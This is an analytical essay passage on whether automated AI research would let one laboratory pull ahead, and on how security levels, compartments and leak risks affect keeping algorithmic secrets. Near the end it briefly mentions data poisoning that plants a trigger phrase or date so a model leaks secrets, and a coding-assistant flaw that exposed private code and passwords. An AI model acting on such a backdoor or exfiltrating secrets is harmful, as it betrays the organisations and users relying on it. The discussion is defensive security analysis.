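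If that is right, automated research can't give a laboratory a large lead unless the laboratory has enough chips to discover the biggest advances. It would then make a lead in compute more valuable, as Gwern expected, and would do much less for a company with clever AI researchers but few chips.

Tom Davidson, whose earlier work Forethought draws on, doubts that experiments need to be so large. He argued that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few teams can afford the largest runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, enough to reveal many advances that an outsider would miss. He thereby concedes much of Davidson's point, because leading companies could then find important advances without constantly training models at full scale.

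Josephson's experiment was also tiny by current standards. Its model was far smaller than even the small one on which DeepSeek first tested its ideas for R1. The experiment also covered only pretraining, while o1's gains came from later training, including reinforcement learning.

Forethought adds that as software becomes more efficient, each experiment needs less compute, so a fixed number of chips can run more of them. AI researchers could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts and stop it once the result is clear. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

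Training time is a separate obstacle. If every new generation needs a two-month run, a developer cannot produce ten generations in a year, however good its research is. Forethought argues that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the run. A 30-fold gain could cut a two-month run to about 20 days and still leave a tenfold gain to make the model more capable. Forethought concluded that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent one.

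METR looked for such limits inside Anthropic. It saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But METR was not confident in this conclusion, having changed its mind several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis. The finding applies to a company whose compute is still growing quickly, so it is weak evidence about Forethought's harder case, in which the number of chips stays fixed.

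### If several laboratories automate at once

Automation opens a gap between companies only if some gain more from it than others. OpenAI is building AI researchers too, and it sells strong models that any rival can use for research. The best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic were still almost level at the start of September 2026, after both companies had used AI heavily in their own research for months. If automation had already opened a gap between them, it would have to be between their unreleased models.

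Lorica points out that METR's estimate for Anthropic falls from about 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic may have sped up more than the industry as a whole, or it may have been partly catching up with OpenAI, which had led for most of the previous two years. Nobody outside the companies can tell these explanations apart without a similar assessment of OpenAI or Google.

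A former employee of a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that automated research would create a "winner-take-all" situation, in which the first company to achieve it gains permanent control over AI's future. Three other participants expected know-how to spread through job changes, spying and parallel discovery, whatever companies did.

Both views could be partly right. Two rich laboratories that automate within weeks of each other would probably stay close in calendar time, though the table above suggests that even a month could matter a lot if *r* were well above 1. A smaller follower would be worse off, because the number of automated researchers a company can run depends on its chips. Forethought estimates that the computers needed to train a frontier model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. A company with a tenth of the compute could run a tenth as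 many, even if it had stolen the same model. Automation could therefore leave developers such as MiniMax and Z.ai much further behind Anthropic while OpenAI and Google kept up.

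## Whether tighter security could keep algorithmic secrets

A laboratory with automated researchers would keep the full benefit of their discoveries only if nobody leaked them. AI companies can secure a model's weights, but the methods used to produce those weights are much harder to protect.

### Why an idea is harder to guard than a file

A model's weights are one very large file, so a company can keep them on a few servers, limit how much data those servers send out, and watch for anyone trying to move terabytes. Algorithmic secrets are harder to contain because, as *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), points out, one method may exist in code, design documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on it.

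Valuable ideas can also be very short. Participants in the study's workshop thought that the transformer's central mechanism could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to defend, so a company can't protect itself by guarding only a few obviously valuable ideas.

Some ideas are also easier for outsiders to detect than others. A small training trick may leave no trace in the finished model, whereas Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider "the concept of reasoning models" easy to notice and reverse-engineer. If they are right, the idea behind o1 was among the hardest kinds of secret to keep, and the fast copying of o1 is weak evidence about methods that customers can't see at work.

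### Aschenbrenner's case for guarding ideas first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series Situational Awareness (2024) that ideas need strong protection years before weights do. He reasoned that stealing GPT-4's weights would have done China little good without the training methods behind them. But laboratories were already inventing the methods they would use to build AGI, so a method stolen in 2024 would still be useful years later.

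He measured the value of these methods in compute. Better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, and he guessed that export controls had raised Chinese developers' costs by about the same factor. A year's worth of leaked methods would therefore cancel out the controls, and several years' worth could be as valuable as a cluster 10 to 100 times larger. Because American laboratories had stopped publishing their methods, he expected them to be years ahead if they kept those methods secret.

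According to Aschenbrenner, thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, and a spy could learn them at San Francisco parties or by looking through office windows. He still thought companies could protect these secrets, because probably only dozens of people need the key details of any one breakthrough. He pointed to trading firms that keep their edge even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. But many trading firms hold departing staff to non-compete clauses, which California does not enforce, and they don't sell a product that shows rivals what is possible.

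Situational Awareness also gives an example of successful secrecy. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite was suitable for a reactor, and reluctantly agreed not to publish this. A German physicist then measured graphite wrongly, and the German bomb project turned to heavy water instead, a mistake that Aschenbrenner thinks doomed it. Fermi's silence helped because publication would have corrected the German error. DeepSeek had made no such error about reinforcement learning, since it had published GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, months before o1 appeared.

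### Known thefts and leaks

Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months, or by mid-2026. No publicly proven theft fits that prediction.

The clearest proven case of theft involves Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied confidential files in 2022 and 2023 while preparing to work for Chinese start-ups. According to the indictment, quoted in Situational Awareness, he pasted the material into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. Prosecutors charged him in 2024, and a federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026. The files mainly concerned Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them, so the case proves the theft of AI secrets but not of a training method.

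In early 2023 a hacker broke into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology. The public learned of this only from press reports in July 2024. OpenAI's executives reportedly believed the hacker had no link to a foreign government.

In 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied files about its Grok models after accepting a job at OpenAI, and then sued OpenAI. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because it did not describe misconduct by the company, but let xAI file a new one. xAI's claims are allegations, as is OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek distilled its models.

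OpenAI tightened its security after DeepSeek released R1. Press reports in July 2025 described limits on which employees could see sensitive projects, computers kept off the internet, and fingerprint locks. But OpenAI had reportedly already restricted who could discuss o1 during its development, and DeepSeek still matched the model.

Aschenbrenner correctly named reinforcement learning as a likely source of the next breakthrough, and a Chinese company had a strong reasoning model about seven months after he wrote. He was less clearly right about how the breakthrough would reach China, because DeepSeek apparently found some of o1's core ideas independently, though undiscovered spying is still possible. By most estimates, American laboratories were only six to nine months ahead in 2026. Either many secrets escaped by one route or another, or they were worth less than Aschenbrenner thought.

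### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 RAND examined how to protect model weights and defined five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop. The 2026 study keeps the same attackers and adds measures to protect algorithmic ideas at each level. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources | Some added measures for ideas |
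|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Intrusion alarms on key computers |
| 2 | Professional hackers seeking easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Sharing research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal staff | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Codenamed compartments with access lists, no personal devices |
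| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Separate encryption for each compartment, soundproof rooms, travel limits |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | No remote work, nobody in two top compartments, living quarters on site |

A company can reach a given security level for weights without reaching it for ideas. At level 2, for example, a company keeps weights on its servers and off laptops, which removes many ways of stealing them. It can't do the same with ideas that researchers need in front of them all day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal ideas, 38 of which also apply to weights. The other six are hiring or questioning former employees, drawing people out in conversation, watching or listening from outside a building, planting devices inside it, reading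 over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later passes secrets on.

The security levels describe what a company would probably need, but nobody has tested them against real spies. They are based partly on the judgement of 20 specialists, only one of whom listed AI research as an area of expertise. The specialists thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. They agreed much more about the first two levels than about whether the strictest measures were worth the disruption.

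Levels 1 and 2 are ordinary good practice, and defence contractors already follow rules like those of level 3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect companies to need years to prepare for levels 4 and 5, and government help with some of the measures. So a company acting alone might stop criminals and many disloyal employees, but probably not a determined government.

### How many people can know a secret

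*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, sets separate security levels for model weights and algorithmic secrets. To reach a given level for secrets, a company must have a 95% chance of stopping the attacker matched to that level from taking more than one kilobyte (roughly 170 words of English) of the ten most useful kilobytes of information from the past month.

Dean puts a frontier model's weights at 2 terabytes and says that stealing secrets requires moving about a million times less data, though by Dean's own figures the difference is about two billion times. Limits on outgoing data, which are among the best defences for weights, therefore do almost nothing to protect ideas.

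Dean estimated that the leading American company had about 1,000 employees with broad access to its secrets in 2024 and would have 2,000 in 2026. He assumed that about 0.5% of them were leaking to China, roughly the rate of spying among the Manhattan Project's most important staff, and that this would rise to 1%. The table shows the chance that a group contains no leakers at those rates, assuming each person's loyalty is independent of everyone else's.

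| People with access | Chance of no leaker at 0.5% each | Chance of no leaker at 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7% | Below 0.01% |
| 200 | 37% | 13% |
| 100 | 61% | 37% |
| 50 | 78% | 61% |

Cutting the number of people who know a secret from 1,000 to 50 greatly reduces the risk of a leak, but a group of 50 still has a fair chance of containing a leaker. The assumed leak rates are guesses, though, and careful vetting might lower them.

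In Dean's forecast, the leading American company limits access to 200 people in 2027 and to about 100 by the end of the year. China's last spy there loses access in August 2027. The company reaches level 5 security for its secrets only in 2028, with the help of superhuman AI surveillance. Dean expected strong protection for ideas to come late, although Aschenbrenner had argued that ideas needed it first. Dean's dates belong to a fictional scenario, but his reasons for the order don't depend on them.

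### What secrecy costs a laboratory

Compartments, which limit each researcher to the information they need, also slow research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary Dr Chen, who chooses training data and wants to know how the data affects another team's secret recipe. With no compartments, a colleague sends her the whole recipe. At level 2, her manager gets her a summary. At level 4, two people must approve the summary, and software tracks everything she writes from it. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and someone carries the answer between buildings under guard. A discovery that requires knowing about both the data and the recipe would be much less likely under those rules.

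Situational Awareness argues that a 10% slowdown from tighter security is worth accepting, because keeping a lead at 90% speed is better than keeping none. It calls this a collective action problem, since a company that slows down alone may lose to its American competitors. But the argument for slowing down assumes that all secrets leak immediately if companies do nothing, and the lag of several months between American and Chinese models suggests that they don't.

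Gan's equation gives a rough test of whether tighter security would widen the gap if it also slowed the leader's research. In the equation, a steady gap equals the difference in research speeds divided by the rate of diffusion. Suppose the follower's own research runs at half the leader's speed. If security slows the leader by 10%, the difference in speed falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so security must reduce diffusion by more than a fifth to widen the gap. If the follower's research runs at 80% of the leader's speed, the same slowdown halves the difference, and security must reduce diffusion by more than half.

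Secrecy is therefore more likely to be worthwhile against a distant follower than against a close competitor. A government that worries mainly about China might welcome limits on sharing research within OpenAI, even if those limits would cause the company to lose ground to Google.

Strict rules would also make hiring harder. Level 4 requires staff to report personal relationships to the company and submit publications and media appearances for review. Many researchers could find a less restrictive job with a competitor. Trade-secret law forbids former employees from handing over confidential methods, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that they may not realise which parts of their knowledge are secret.

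### AI workers as keepers of secrets

Using AIs as researchers could ease many of these problems. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* asks readers to imagine a scientist on a secret North Korean military project who can't leave the site, takes frequent lie-detector tests and knows that the authorities record every conversation. Treating people like that is expensive and makes them work badly. A company could cheaply do the equivalent to AI workers by storing everything they read and write, questioning them as often as it liked, and erasing their memories when a task was finished.

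A few scientists could direct thousands of AI workers, so far fewer people would know the secrets. AI systems could also monitor the remaining staff's computers and predict who was likely to leak. Compartments might hinder work less too, because an AI assistant with wide access could give each employee only the information needed for the task.

One weakness of the plan, which the post concedes, is that storing an AI's outputs doesn't guarantee that anyone understands what it is doing. Another is that an assistant that can read all of a company's code may reveal one team's secrets to another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a flaw in GitHub's coding assistant, which researchers demonstrated in 2025, that let an attacker extract code and passwords from private projects. An enemy could also tamper with training data so that a model behaves normally until a certain phrase or date prompts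 it to leak secrets. Level 4 therefore bans AI coding assistants that run on outside computers.

Replacing researchers with AI would leave fewer people who could leak secrets, but it would again put much of a laboratory's know-how in a file that could be stolen. A rival that hires one researcher gets only what that person remembers, whereas one that steals an AI researcher's weights can run as many copies as its chips allow. Aschenbrenner feared this theft more than any other, because a country far behind could use the stolen model to automate its own research immediately. He also warned that companies might run AI researchers in the large data centres that serve customers, which he expected to be less well protected than those used for training.

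### Who could check a secret laboratory

Security measures that stop spies also stop whistleblowers. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* warns that a secret intelligence explosion would leave outsiders with no say in decisions that affected them. In the discussion below the post, one participant said that an employee who raised the alarm would need proof, such as the model's research or records of its work. A secure laboratory would be designed to keep that material inside.

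This objection is serious if the lead is large enough to be decisive, because the few people who controlled the secret would face the least scrutiny when they had the most power. Another participant thought governments could cope if only one or two companies were close to a breakthrough, since they would know which ones to police. But governments would also need access to those companies' internal models.

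A company can keep secrets from rivals without hiding them from everyone. RAND's security level 2 includes protected channels for whistleblowers. A company can also let inspectors in under a promise of confidentiality, as Anthropic did with METR, though the public then has to trust the inspectors about much of what they saw.

### What security could have done about R1

A method can spread by several routes, and security affects only some of them.

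| Route | What security can do | Part it played in R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen files | Stop most criminals, and hinder states | No public evidence of theft |
| Loose talk and press leaks | Reduce them by telling fewer people | Press reports described OpenAI's reasoning project before its release |
| Staff who change jobs | Keep files, but not memories, from leaving | None known |
| Announcements and test scores | Nothing, because the company publishes them | Proved that the approach worked |
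| Outputs of released models | Make distillation harder | Disputed |
| Independent discovery | Nothing | OpenAI's research chief said it had happened |

The effect of the press leak is the easiest to estimate. In July 2024, two months before o1-preview, reporters described an OpenAI project, codenamed Strawberry, that used special training after pretraining to improve a model's reasoning. If DeepSeek began its work because of that report, perfect secrecy at OpenAI might have delayed R1 by about two months, increasing its lag behind o1-preview from 130 days to roughly 190. If DeepSeek was already heading in that direction, as its early work on GRPO suggests, the delay would have been close to zero.

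Tighter security would probably extend a company's lead more if its discovery left no visible trace in the product, especially if the company announced nothing. A rival would then have to steal the method, hear about it from someone, or find it independently. Security can make the first two much harder, but it can't stop a rival's own researchers, who may include AI systems by then, from finding the method themselves.
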